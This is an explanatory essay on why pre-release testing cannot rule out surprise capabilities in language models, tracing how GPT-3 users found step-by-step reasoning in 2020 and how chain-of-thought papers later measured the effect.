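# Surprise capabilities in deployed language models: why testing before release cannot rule them out

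## What a test of a language model can and cannot show

In April 2023, Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that "there is no known evaluation or analysis procedure that can rule out surprises". He argued that no known test or inspection before release can assure a developer that users will not later find important behaviour that the developer did not know about. His example was OpenAI's GPT-3, whose users found in 2020 that it could solve problems it otherwise failed if they had it write out the steps.

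The claim is compatible with tests finding a great deal, and it does not imply that every model has hidden dangers. The word "known" limits it to the methods of 2023, so a better method could overturn it. "Rule out" sets a high standard, since a procedure can make a surprise less likely without excluding it. Bowman also put the sentence in a discussion section that he warned was more speculative in places than the rest of his paper and reflected views that others in the field might not share.

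The claim's importance depends on what a test of a language model measures, which depends on how the model works.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short units of text, usually fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software then picks one token, either at random according to those probabilities or by taking the likeliest, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The glossary in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives the name "autoregressive" to a model that generates each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole response y to a text x is therefore a product of many small steps:

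p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The software usually picks each token at random, so the same input can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Each step takes in everything written so far, including the model's own output. Once a model has written "17 × 4 = 68", the next step can use the 68.

A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model. A plain prompt might be an unfinished sentence such as "The French word for cat is". A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the real question. For instance, it might list three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word followed by a blank. The examples change only the text that the model continues, not the model itself, but they are often enough to get it to perform a task that it fails without them.

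Language models are trained in two main stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and gradually adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text, so it may respond to an instruction by adding more instructions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the developer also rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

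Developers don't write down a list of the skills the model should have at either stage. They choose the data and the rewards, train the model, and then test it to see what it can do. Bowman describes the habit of following instructions as grafted on with highly imperfect tools. He thinks this partly explains why a model will often fail a task worded one way and complete it when someone rephrases the request.

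### What a score measures

The most common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. To run one, the tester must choose a version of the model, the wording of the questions, a scaffold and a budget. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The budget limits how much text the model may generate and how many attempts it gets. The score measures how this whole combination performs.

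Allowing a model more attempts can be enough to turn a failure into a success. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on one attempt in a hundred. A tester who allows a single attempt will record a failure 99 times out of 100. If the tester instead allows the same model a hundred independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer, the probability of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

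*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do, if it leaves out the test's set-up, is really a claim about one testing configuration. The paper uses simple arithmetic to illustrate how small losses compound. If a tester chooses a weaker option on nine settings and each choice keeps 95 per cent of the performance, 63 per cent remains; at 90 per cent each, 39 per cent remains. The calculation assumes that the settings act independently, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification, because in practice a good choice on one setting can make up for a poor one on another. The estimates for particular settings are also rough. For example, the comparison behind the figure for a weaker scaffold changes the model as well as the scaffold. The arithmetic therefore illustrates how losses can compound but does not measure how much performance is lost in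 practice.

Their audit of the research literature is better supported. They identified 18,574 papers from between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. Some recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out a long chain of thought (intermediate steps) before answering, and testers can often switch it on or off. Only 21.2 per cent of full-text articles on such models reported which setting the tests had used. An estimated 52.5 per cent of the audited abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A claim that "AI fails at diagnosis" may be based on tests of a small model with its reasoning switched off and no tools. NIST, the US standards agency, observed in a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge".

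A success shows that the model can do the task at least once, under the conditions of the test. The model may have memorised the answer from its training data, though, and Bowman warns against inferring a general ability from one good example. He still rates positive results on well-designed tests as much more reliable than negative ones. When a model fails a test, it might still do the task under other conditions. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article by the think tank CFG, uses lying as an example. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, the tester has strong evidence that it can lie, but if it lies in none, the tester has learned only about those hundred situations. If those situations were a random sample, a hundred honest answers would suggest, at 95 per cent confidence, that the model lies in fewer than about 3 per cent of situations of the same sort. That estimate does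 not cover situations of a different sort, which users create often after release.

Test scores can also overstate a model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the poor match between test results and performance in the world, and stresses most that systems do well on tidy test questions and worse on messy real work. This is compatible with Bowman's claim, because a model can be less useful than its scores suggest at the tasks on the test and still be more able than anyone suspects at a task that nobody has tried properly.

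### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A capability is something a model can do under at least some conditions of use, whether or not it does so by default. A woman who can swim still has that ability when she is at her desk, but someone who watched her only at the office would not see it.

A propensity is how a model tends to behave in a given setting, rather than what it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average the three are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious person takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the chance of $500, though both may be able to work out these averages.

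The same researchers turn the distinction into mathematics. A standard model from the theory of examinations gives the probability of success on a question as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the probability of success depends on the difference between them. The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability always raises it. A propensity such as caution, however, can spoil a decision when there is too much of it or too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, one rising past a lower limit and one falling past an upper limit, and adjust the product so that success is most likely between the limits. As the upper limit goes to infinity, their formula reduces to the ordinary one for ability. They used prompts to push models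 from six families towards one extreme or the other, and found that ability and propensity together predicted success on tasks better than either did alone.

Safety requires separate tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recommend that developers assess both how capable a model is of causing extreme harm and how inclined it is to do so. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own tendencies are bad. Good behaviour in ordinary use doesn't show that a model lacks those abilities, because a malicious user will make different requests.

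Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability. A model that fails a test may pass it with a better prompt, more attempts, tools or further training, just as a pupil who gets a long multiplication wrong in his head may get it right with pencil and paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy, which commits the company to using prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The reviewers gave the policy half marks on this criterion because the company had not shown that its elicitation efforts would match those of the people it was worried about.

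*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) treats elicitation as a search for the prompt x that gives the highest expected value of U, a score for how fully an output shows the behaviour in question. The expected score from the best prompt found so far is a level the model can reach, but the tester cannot treat it as an upper limit without some reason to think that no better prompt exists.

Further training is the awkward item on the list, since it may teach the model something new and so reveal nothing about what was there before. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a way to think about the border. Much reinforcement learning rewards good responses but penalises the model for straying from where it began. The ideal result of such training is

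q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β),

where p₀ is the probability the original model gave to a response, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula reweights what the original model could already produce. A response that began a thousand times rarer than its rival overtakes it once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. From outside, this can look like the sudden arrival of a new skill, although the original model would have shown the behaviour to anyone who drew enough samples.

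Softmax gives some probability to almost any string of tokens, so in a strict sense nearly every model can write nearly anything, including a correct proof that would take it 10³⁰ attempts. An ability like that has no practical use, so Li and Liu count only what a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. They call training "elicitation" when it makes behaviour already within reach more reliable, and "creation" when it brings new behaviour within reach. They acknowledge that there is no single agreed way to measure what is within reach. Because this depends on the budget, any claim that a model has or lacks a capability rests on an assumption about how much effort someone will put in.

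### Three things people call a surprise

Much confusion about unexpected abilities comes from using one word for different events.

Bowman notes that a model may consistently fail a task that a new model, trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well. Shevlane and colleagues list this under "emergence". These capabilities are hard to forecast because they don't show up in tests of the smaller model. Once the larger model exists, though, a developer who thinks of the task can test for it.

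In other cases the model does not change, but people discover an ability it had all along by trying a new kind of prompt or building a better scaffold. Shevlane and colleagues call this a "capability overhang" and, like Bowman, use GPT-3 as an example. If the model has already been released and the developer did not know of the ability, it is a surprise capability. The developer can miss such an ability even after testing the finished model on the very tasks in question.

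Tests also miss behaviour that nobody thought to test. CFG recounts how two researchers discovered that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", replied with a definition of the word "distribute". This was a fault rather than a hidden skill, and a tester who had thought to try the string would have seen it at once.

The central case is an undiscovered ability in a finished model, which is what Bowman's sentence describes. It bears directly on the decision to release a model, which depends on what the developer believes that model can do. The other two cases can lead to it. Each larger model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and any that testing misses are surprise capabilities from the day of release. Untested behaviour occurs when users create situations that testers did not imagine, and in such situations someone may discover an ability that the tests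 missed.

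## 2020: users of GPT-3 find that it can solve problems step by step

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on arithmetic before it opened the model to outside users in June 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the May 2020 paper in which Tom Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3, reports the results. The tests were careful, but they did not reveal that the model could solve problems step by step, which players of a computer game discovered in July.

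### What OpenAI tested

Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random examples of each of ten kinds of problem. They wrote every problem in plain English, in the form "Q: What is 24 times 42? A:", and counted a reply as correct only if it matched the answer exactly. In the main version of the test, they first gave GPT-3 some solved examples in the same form. It scored as follows.

| Task | Correct answers |
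|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Three one-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |

OpenAI's researchers checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers to the arithmetic problems they tested it on. They found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data, and only 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggested to them that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation.

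The test measured how well GPT-3 could multiply without writing out any steps. Every solved example in the prompt gave the answer straight after the question, and GPT-3 had to answer the same way. It got 19.8 per cent of the two-digit products right with no example, 27.4 per cent with one and 29.2 per cent with the full set. A reader of these results would have concluded that GPT-3 was bad at multiplication, and because extra examples had almost stopped helping, the score looked like a limit. Brown and colleagues never claimed that 29.2 per cent was the best GPT-3 could do, but they did describe two-digit multiplication as "an especially computationally intensive operation", which offers a natural explanation for a low score.

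### Characters who show their working

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types what his character does and a language model writes what happens next. The game first ran on GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, and had more than a million players by mid-February 2020, according to *Over the years, you have trained yourself to understand the human language*, a study of the game. That summer it gained a premium version, Dragon, which ran on GPT-3. Dragon cost $10 a month with a free first week, according to members of the forum MetaFilter writing that August in the thread *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020).

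Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist with early access to GPT-3, describes what happened next in *NN Inner Monologue*. In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon and early users of OpenAI's service noticed that GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication, as Brown and colleagues had found. They then discovered that they could get it to give the right answer by writing a conversation in which a fictional character solved the problem step by step.

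The multiplication from OpenAI's test can illustrate this. A player writes a scene in which his character asks a mathematics teacher to work out 24 × 42 and explain each step. Such a story usually continues with an explanation, so the model has the teacher work out that 24 × 40 is 960 and that 24 × 2 is 48. The teacher then adds these two products, which are already in the text, to get 1,008.

Gwern keeps a list of the surviving records in his *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*. Several come from the video-game board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. In one thread, the players talked to Holo, a "Wise Wolf". In another, someone got Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, to do arithmetic. The earliest records with an exact date are two tweets of 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid, who had been getting AI Dungeon characters to break math problems into steps. In the second tweet,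 kleptid reported that GPT-3 could also learn to check answers by brute force, trying candidates one after another until one fits.

Zachary Robertson published a fuller exchange in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), with his own prompts in bold. He asked how to sum the items in a list recursively, meaning with a procedure that applies itself to smaller and smaller parts of the list, and added that the answer involved two steps. GPT-3 first gave a vague instruction to take the item from the first step, put it into the second and repeat. Robertson accepted the first continuation he got unless he noted otherwise, and he dealt with mistakes within the conversation instead of deleting them. Sometimes GPT-3 also wrote his next question. He had decided beforehand to cut the text at the end of each answer, but he allowed himself to ask the same question if he thought it was a good one.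 He called the method slow and offered it only as a proof of concept.

Robertson may have done some of the work himself, since his first prompt told GPT-3 how many steps to expect. One reader, commenting on *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, thought he had contributed only a little, but warned that the examples most likely to spread would be those in which the human's contribution was hardest to see. The objection is a good one. A player who asks for 24 × 40 and then for 24 × 2 has found the method himself and left GPT-3 the easy arithmetic, whereas one who only asks a character to explain each step has supplied a format, and the model produces the method and the numbers.

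Nobody was counting failures. Another player tried to teach AI Dungeon's characters to balance parentheses and failed with most of them, even those he described as mathematicians. They tended to write the answer on a blackboard that the reader couldn't see, and the narrator then announced that it was correct. The records from July 2020 show that GPT-3 could solve such problems under some conditions, but not how often. Researchers didn't measure that until 2021 and 2022.

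AI Dungeon was also an awkward place to run experiments. Nick Walton (2020), whose company made the game, wrote on 2 August that the company used GPT-2 for the first reply to any custom prompt, to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service. Later replies came from a version of GPT-3 that the company had fine-tuned and adjusted. Anyone who typed in a single question and judged GPT-3 by the reply was therefore judging GPT-2. This problem affects long dialogues less, and Gwern's account also credits people who used OpenAI's service directly.

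### Why the steps help

Gwern offers a simple model of the effect in *NN Inner Monologue*. If a problem takes n steps, and each succeeds with probability P, then the whole calculation succeeds with probability

Pⁿ.

A modest gain in the reliability of each step makes a large difference to the result. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will solve a five-step problem 59 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will solve it 95 per cent of the time.

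More steps also mean more chances to go wrong, so writing them out helps only if each step is a good deal easier than the whole problem. For two-digit multiplication, this condition is fairly easy to meet. With three steps, GPT-3 would beat the 29.2 per cent accuracy that OpenAI reported as long as each step succeeded more than about 66 per cent of the time, because 0.66³ is roughly 0.29. GPT-3 could already add three-digit numbers correctly 80 per cent of the time.

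Gwern speculates that GPT-3 did not write out the steps unprompted because most of the text it learned to imitate gives an answer without the working. On his account, GPT-3 can carry a half-finished calculation from one token to the next only in the text itself, so when it left out the steps, it guessed. If this is right, the low score depended more on the kind of document the prompt resembled than on what the model could calculate.

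Arram Sabeti, another early user, showed that the quality of GPT-3's fiction also depended on the prompt. He gave GPT-3 the title and author of an invented story, changed only the line above them, and ran each version five times. When the line described the text as an award-winning short story, the prose was often polished. When it described the text as a story from a fan-fiction website, GPT-3 made more spelling and grammar mistakes, even though it was still able to spell correctly.

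### Gwern's maxim

On 17 July 2020, the day of kleptid's tweets, Gwern posted what he called a reminder for GPT-3 users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling a model means letting it generate text, so his point applies to any test that consists of asking questions and reading the replies. Gwern added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. Sabeti likewise said that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

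OpenAI's own paper tested GPT-3 on Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, about what random guessing would score. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, none of which did well, and suggested that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text. Gwern's directory lists a prompt from the same year, by Brockman, that scored 69 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Brockman's comes from the development set, the questions set aside for trying things out, and a prompt adjusted against those questions may end up fitted to them. But that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of almost 20 points.

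The first half of the maxim needs some care, because one right answer proves little if it was easy to guess. If the answer is a single digit and the model picks digits at random, it has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being right at least once in ten tries. A player who keeps asking until he likes the reply will think he has found an ability. Products of two-digit numbers are much harder to guess by luck.

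An enthusiast can use the second half of the maxim as an excuse, blaming the prompt for every failure and never admitting that GPT-3 can't do something. But the maxim only leaves open whether an ability is there. It gives no reason to believe that it is, and at some point most people will stop looking. *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a user's collection of notes, recommends giving up once several different prompts have failed, because even if GPT-3 can do the task, finding out how may be a waste of time. That is sensible advice for someone with a job to finish, but less useful to a developer who wants to know that a model lacks some dangerous ability.

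### Five weeks or several months?

Bowman wrote in 2023 that users discovered GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning several months after its broad deployment, but records from 2020 show a shorter interval. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and gradually admitted users through an online service, an API. MetaFilter members were discussing the new service on 11 June, in the thread *Those neural nets sure are weird, making all those weird noises* (2020). Gwern (2020) was posting about his GPT-3 parodies of Harry Potter by 18 June. By 15 July, in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), MetaFilter users were discussing AI Dungeon as a way to try the model, alongside an interview with GPT-3 by someone who had beta access. The tweets by kleptid came on 17 July, about five weeks after the API opened.

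GPT-3 had no single public launch that summer, so the length of the delay depends on whose access it is measured from. It depends even more on whether it ends when players discovered the technique or when the first research papers on it appeared, in 2021. "Several months" fits the time to publication better than the time to discovery. The dating of the 4chan threads has been similarly vague. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (2026), an essay by Andresen, begins the story in "late 2020", but kleptid's tweets and Gwern's account both put the discovery in July.

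People playing a game took only about five weeks to find an ability that OpenAI's published tests had missed on the same kind of arithmetic problem. This suggests that a fairly small, curious group with access to a model can quickly reveal what the model can do, well before most of the public can use it.

### What was new

The idea that a machine does better if it writes out its reasoning is older than GPT-3. In 2017 Ling and colleagues published *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, on training a model to solve algebra word problems and explain the solutions. OpenAI's researchers could have known of it, and could easily have put a few worked solutions into their prompts.

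Ling and colleagues had to train a model to give explanations, whereas the players of 2020 changed only the text they gave to a model trained to predict text in general. *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, by researchers at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes the later research papers as a combination of two older ideas, prompting and explanations, which lets a language model show its working without supervised training. That description fits the players equally well. Those who used OpenAI's own service had the same model that had scored 29.2 per cent in May, so the ability must have been there when Brown and colleagues ran their test.

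That makes GPT-3 a good example of a surprise capability, although published tests can't rule out that someone at OpenAI had privately noticed the effect. Gwern states that nobody predicted it and that users found it by experimenting after the release, which is consistent with the public record.

GPT-3's ability to solve problems step by step is a weaker example of a capability that no test could have caught, because one more prompt would have revealed it. But that prompt is obvious only in hindsight. In May 2020 it was one of a great many ways to ask for the product of two numbers. Users also found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved greatly when they wrote long numbers with commas, because of how the software splits numbers into tokens. A tester can easily try any one of these ideas, but it is hard to think of them all.

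### The dispute over credit

In April 2026 The Atlantic published "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'", by staff writer Alex Reisner. AI companies claim that their chatbots can reason about problems, but Reisner argues that the companies are just copying a trick that gamers on 4chan invented in 2020.

The records support him over the academic researchers on who came first, since their papers on "scratchpads" and "chain of thought" date from 2021 and 2022. Gwern largely agrees, and puts "rediscovered" in quotation marks when he writes about them. It is less certain whether 4chan was ahead of everyone else. Gwern's directory lists the newest items first and places the 4chan threads below kleptid's tweets, which implies that the threads are older, but it gives only the year for the threads.

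The charge of copying is harder to support. Some researchers knew of the players' experiments, and by 2021 they were citing kleptid and Robertson. Others could have reached the same idea through the work of Ling and colleagues without reading a gaming forum, and the earlier date of a 4chan thread doesn't show which route they took. The word "just" also leaves out what companies did with the trick afterwards. By 2023, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, developers routinely trained models on written-out reasoning, which brought large gains in ability. The players found in 2020 that GPT-3 could already solve problems step by step if someone asked in the right way, while later models do it without being asked because their developers trained them to.

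## 2021–2022: researchers measure the effect

Between February 2021 and May 2022, researchers published four papers on the players' technique. Three of them compare scores with and without written steps, and the results leave little doubt that the steps help large models a great deal. It is harder to say how much the steps helped the GPT-3 of 2020, because the best-known scores come from versions that OpenAI had since trained further.

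### A description in place of examples

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 usually did better with more solved examples in its prompt. A common interpretation was that the model learned the task from the examples. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) proposed instead that the examples mostly show GPT-3 which task to perform, out of those it can already do. Nobody could learn French from ten translated sentences, so a model that translates properly after reading them must have learned French beforehand. If so, a good description of the task should work as well as the examples.

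Researchers compared prompts for French-to-English translation on two smaller versions of GPT-3, Babbage and Curie. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. With ten examples in OpenAI's format, Babbage scored 25.1 and Curie 27.9. With no examples and a prompt saying that a masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase, the scores rose to 26.5 and 32.9. Curie scored 33.3 with a prompt that only labelled the French and English lines. Adding a solved example to that prompt lowered its score to 27.6, and the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story.

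This is fairly thin evidence. Reynolds and McDonell had the time and money to test only one task. OpenAI had reported scores of 36.4 and 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than any of the new prompts scored, and they could not repeat the 64-example test through OpenAI's service. Their result suggests that a good description can replace ten examples, but not that it can replace 64.

Reynolds and McDonell also wrote prompts that made GPT-3 break a problem into parts before answering, but they did not measure how much these prompts helped. They credited Robertson and kleptid with earlier experiments of this kind.

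### Training a model to use a scratchpad

At the end of 2021, researchers from MIT and Google reported in *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) how models scored when made to write their intermediate results in a "scratchpad", a stretch of text before the answer. To add 29 and 57, for instance, a model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, and finally that the answer is 86.

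Researchers first fine-tuned models on 100,000 sums with numbers of up to eight digits. The models had between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Above a certain size, models that had learned to write out their intermediate steps in a scratchpad could do the sums, while models that had learned from the answers alone failed at every size. On longer numbers, of nine and ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely.

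Fine-tuning teaches the model the method, so these results are weak evidence of what a model could do without it. In more relevant experiments, Nye and colleagues prompted a 137-billion-parameter Google model without fine-tuning it. They gave it four solved examples and asked it to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. It got 8.8 per cent right when it answered directly and 20.1 per cent when it worked out each term first.

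Nye and colleagues also asked the same model to predict the output of short computer programs. Its score rose from 11 per cent to 26.5 per cent when it used a scratchpad to write down the state of the program after each line, but the higher score depended on a change to the marking rule. The model often traced the program correctly but named the final value "v0" instead of "output", the name the test required. Under the original rule, it would have scored roughly zero with the scratchpad, and a tester would have concluded that the scratchpad destroyed its ability to run programs.

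The scratchpad did not always help. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on only 374 programming problems written by people, it predicted the results of such programs correctly 5 per cent of the time with a scratchpad and 10 per cent without. The scratchpad helped on programs of this kind only after the researchers added more training data.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Researchers at Google gave the technique its lasting name, chain-of-thought prompting, in a January 2022 paper that they later extended. In the final version, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested it without further training, changing only the solved examples in the prompt.

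"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" includes an example with two arithmetic questions. In the standard format, the prompt contains the first question with only its answer, followed by the second question. The first is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer given is 11. The second is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model copies the format of the first answer and immediately answers 27, but the correct answer is 9.

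In the chain-of-thought format, the questions are the same but the example answer includes the working: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model now copies that format and gets the right answer. It writes that the cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20, which leaves 23 − 20 = 3, and that 6 more make 3 + 6 = 9. The example doesn't mention apples, and it uses multiplication and addition, whereas the new problem needs subtraction and addition.

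Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples like this by hand and used them on several sets of word problems. The hardest set was GSM8K, made up of school mathematics problems that take several steps. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150 per cent. To find his profit, the model has to work out that the house is now worth $200,000 and that he has spent $130,000, then subtract to get $70,000.

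The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved. LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 are Google models, and Codex is an OpenAI model for writing code.

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |
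| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The previous record of 55 per cent belonged to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on problems of this kind and paired with a second model to check the answers. PaLM and Codex both beat it with eight examples and no extra training.

Smaller models generally gained nothing, and many got worse. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0 to 2.4 per cent, and a LaMDA model with 8 billion fell from 3.2 to 1.6 per cent. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and they concluded that the technique helps only at around 100 billion parameters. Their own results show that the threshold varies with the model and the task. PaLM with 62 billion parameters tripled its score on GSM8K, from 9.6 to 29.9 per cent. On MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems, even PaLM with 8 billion parameters rose from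 4.2 to 15.8 per cent.

Working in steps also made little difference or slightly lowered scores on problems that needed only one operation. Text-davinci-002 went from 90.9 to 88.8 per cent on such problems, and from 79.5 to 73.5 per cent on a set of common-sense questions.

The results also depended on who wrote the examples. On a task that involved tracking a coin as people flipped it, LaMDA scored 99.6 per cent with one researcher's examples and 71.4 per cent with another's, compared with about 50 per cent in the standard format. In early experiments, two of the researchers failed to write examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. A third then wrote examples that enabled the model to do it perfectly. Without the third researcher, the team would probably have reported that the model couldn't do the task.

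Wei and colleagues reached a conclusion similar to Gwern's 2020 maxim. They wrote that "standard prompting only provides a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models", and asked what other kinds of prompt might expand the range of tasks models can do.

### One sentence instead of examples

A person who writes out eight worked examples may be teaching the model the method, so that the model contributes only the arithmetic. The same objection applied to some of the players' dialogues. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step."

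The researchers ran the model twice on each problem. On the first run, it continued from that sentence and wrote out its reasoning. They then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the end of the text, ran the model again and took the first number it produced as its answer.

Text-davinci-002 solved 17.7 per cent of the MultiArith problems without the sentence and 78.7 per cent with it. On GSM8K, the sentence raised the score from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent. Eight solved examples without steps raised the GSM8K score only to 15.6 per cent, and eight with steps raised it to 48.7 per cent, so the sentence alone produced most of the improvement that the worked examples did. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, improved by a similar amount. The sentence contains no information about arithmetic, so the method must have come from the model.

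Kojima and colleagues compared 16 sentences on MultiArith. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which Reynolds and McDonell had used without measuring its effect, scored 72.2 per cent. The shorter "Let's think" scored 57.5 per cent. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8 per cent and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5 per cent, both close to the score with no added sentence. The improvement came from encouraging the model to work through the problem, but sentences with similar meanings still differed by more than 20 points.

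Some of the paper's other gains came partly from how the researchers collected the answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sentence appeared to raise the score from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent. But the gain disappeared when the researchers asked for the final answer with a plain "The answer is". The model then scored 54.3 per cent without the sentence and 52.3 per cent with it. The original 12.7 per cent is far worse than guessing, which suggests that many of the replies weren't in a form that could be marked. On MultiArith, the score still rose from 22.7 to 79.3 per cent with the plain phrase.

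### Why written steps help

All these models are Transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Nye and colleagues suggest that this is partly why the models struggle with calculations. A model that has to answer immediately cannot use more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. If it writes out the steps first, it runs again for every token, so a longer solution gets more computation.

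The written text also serves as working memory, as Gwern had suggested. In the cafeteria problem, once the text contains "23 − 20 = 3", only the addition remains. Nye and colleagues add that writing a result down forces the model to choose a specific token, which may prevent small errors inside the network from accumulating. But a wrong token also becomes part of the text, and later steps may rely on it.

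In the first version of their paper, Wei and colleagues tested three simpler explanations with the 137-billion-parameter model. They changed the responses shown in the examples and compared the percentage of problems the model solved.

| What the model writes | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| The steps, then the answer | 45.0 | 14.8 |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.7 | 5.7 |
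| A row of dots, then the answer | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| The answer, then the steps | 7.6 | 5.9 |

The row of dots tests whether extra computation alone improves the model's score. The model runs again for each dot, but the dots contain no intermediate results, and the score didn't improve. This is evidence against the idea that more tokens help regardless of their content. It doesn't rule out that a model could learn to use the dots, because this one wasn't trained to and each row was only as long as the equation needed to solve the problem.

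Putting the steps after the answer tests whether worked examples help only by prompting the model to recall relevant knowledge. The prompt contains the same explanations as before, but the model has to answer before it can write its own. It scored about the same as with the standard format, so the model must be using the steps it writes.

The equation tests whether the model benefits merely from writing down the right formula. An equation helped on problems with one or two operations but not on MultiArith or GSM8K, partly because the model made arithmetic errors. When Wei and colleagues passed the equations to a calculator program, the MultiArith score rose from 5.7 to 29.9 per cent, so the model had often written a usable equation and then miscalculated the answer. With full steps and the calculator, the score reached 55.4 per cent. The difference of about 25 points suggests that the steps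 also help a model work out what a question means.

Errors in arithmetic also multiply from step to step, as in Gwern's toy model. Wei and colleagues measured a similar effect in their model, which correctly calculated 83 per cent of equations with one operation, 36 per cent with two and 9.5 per cent with three.

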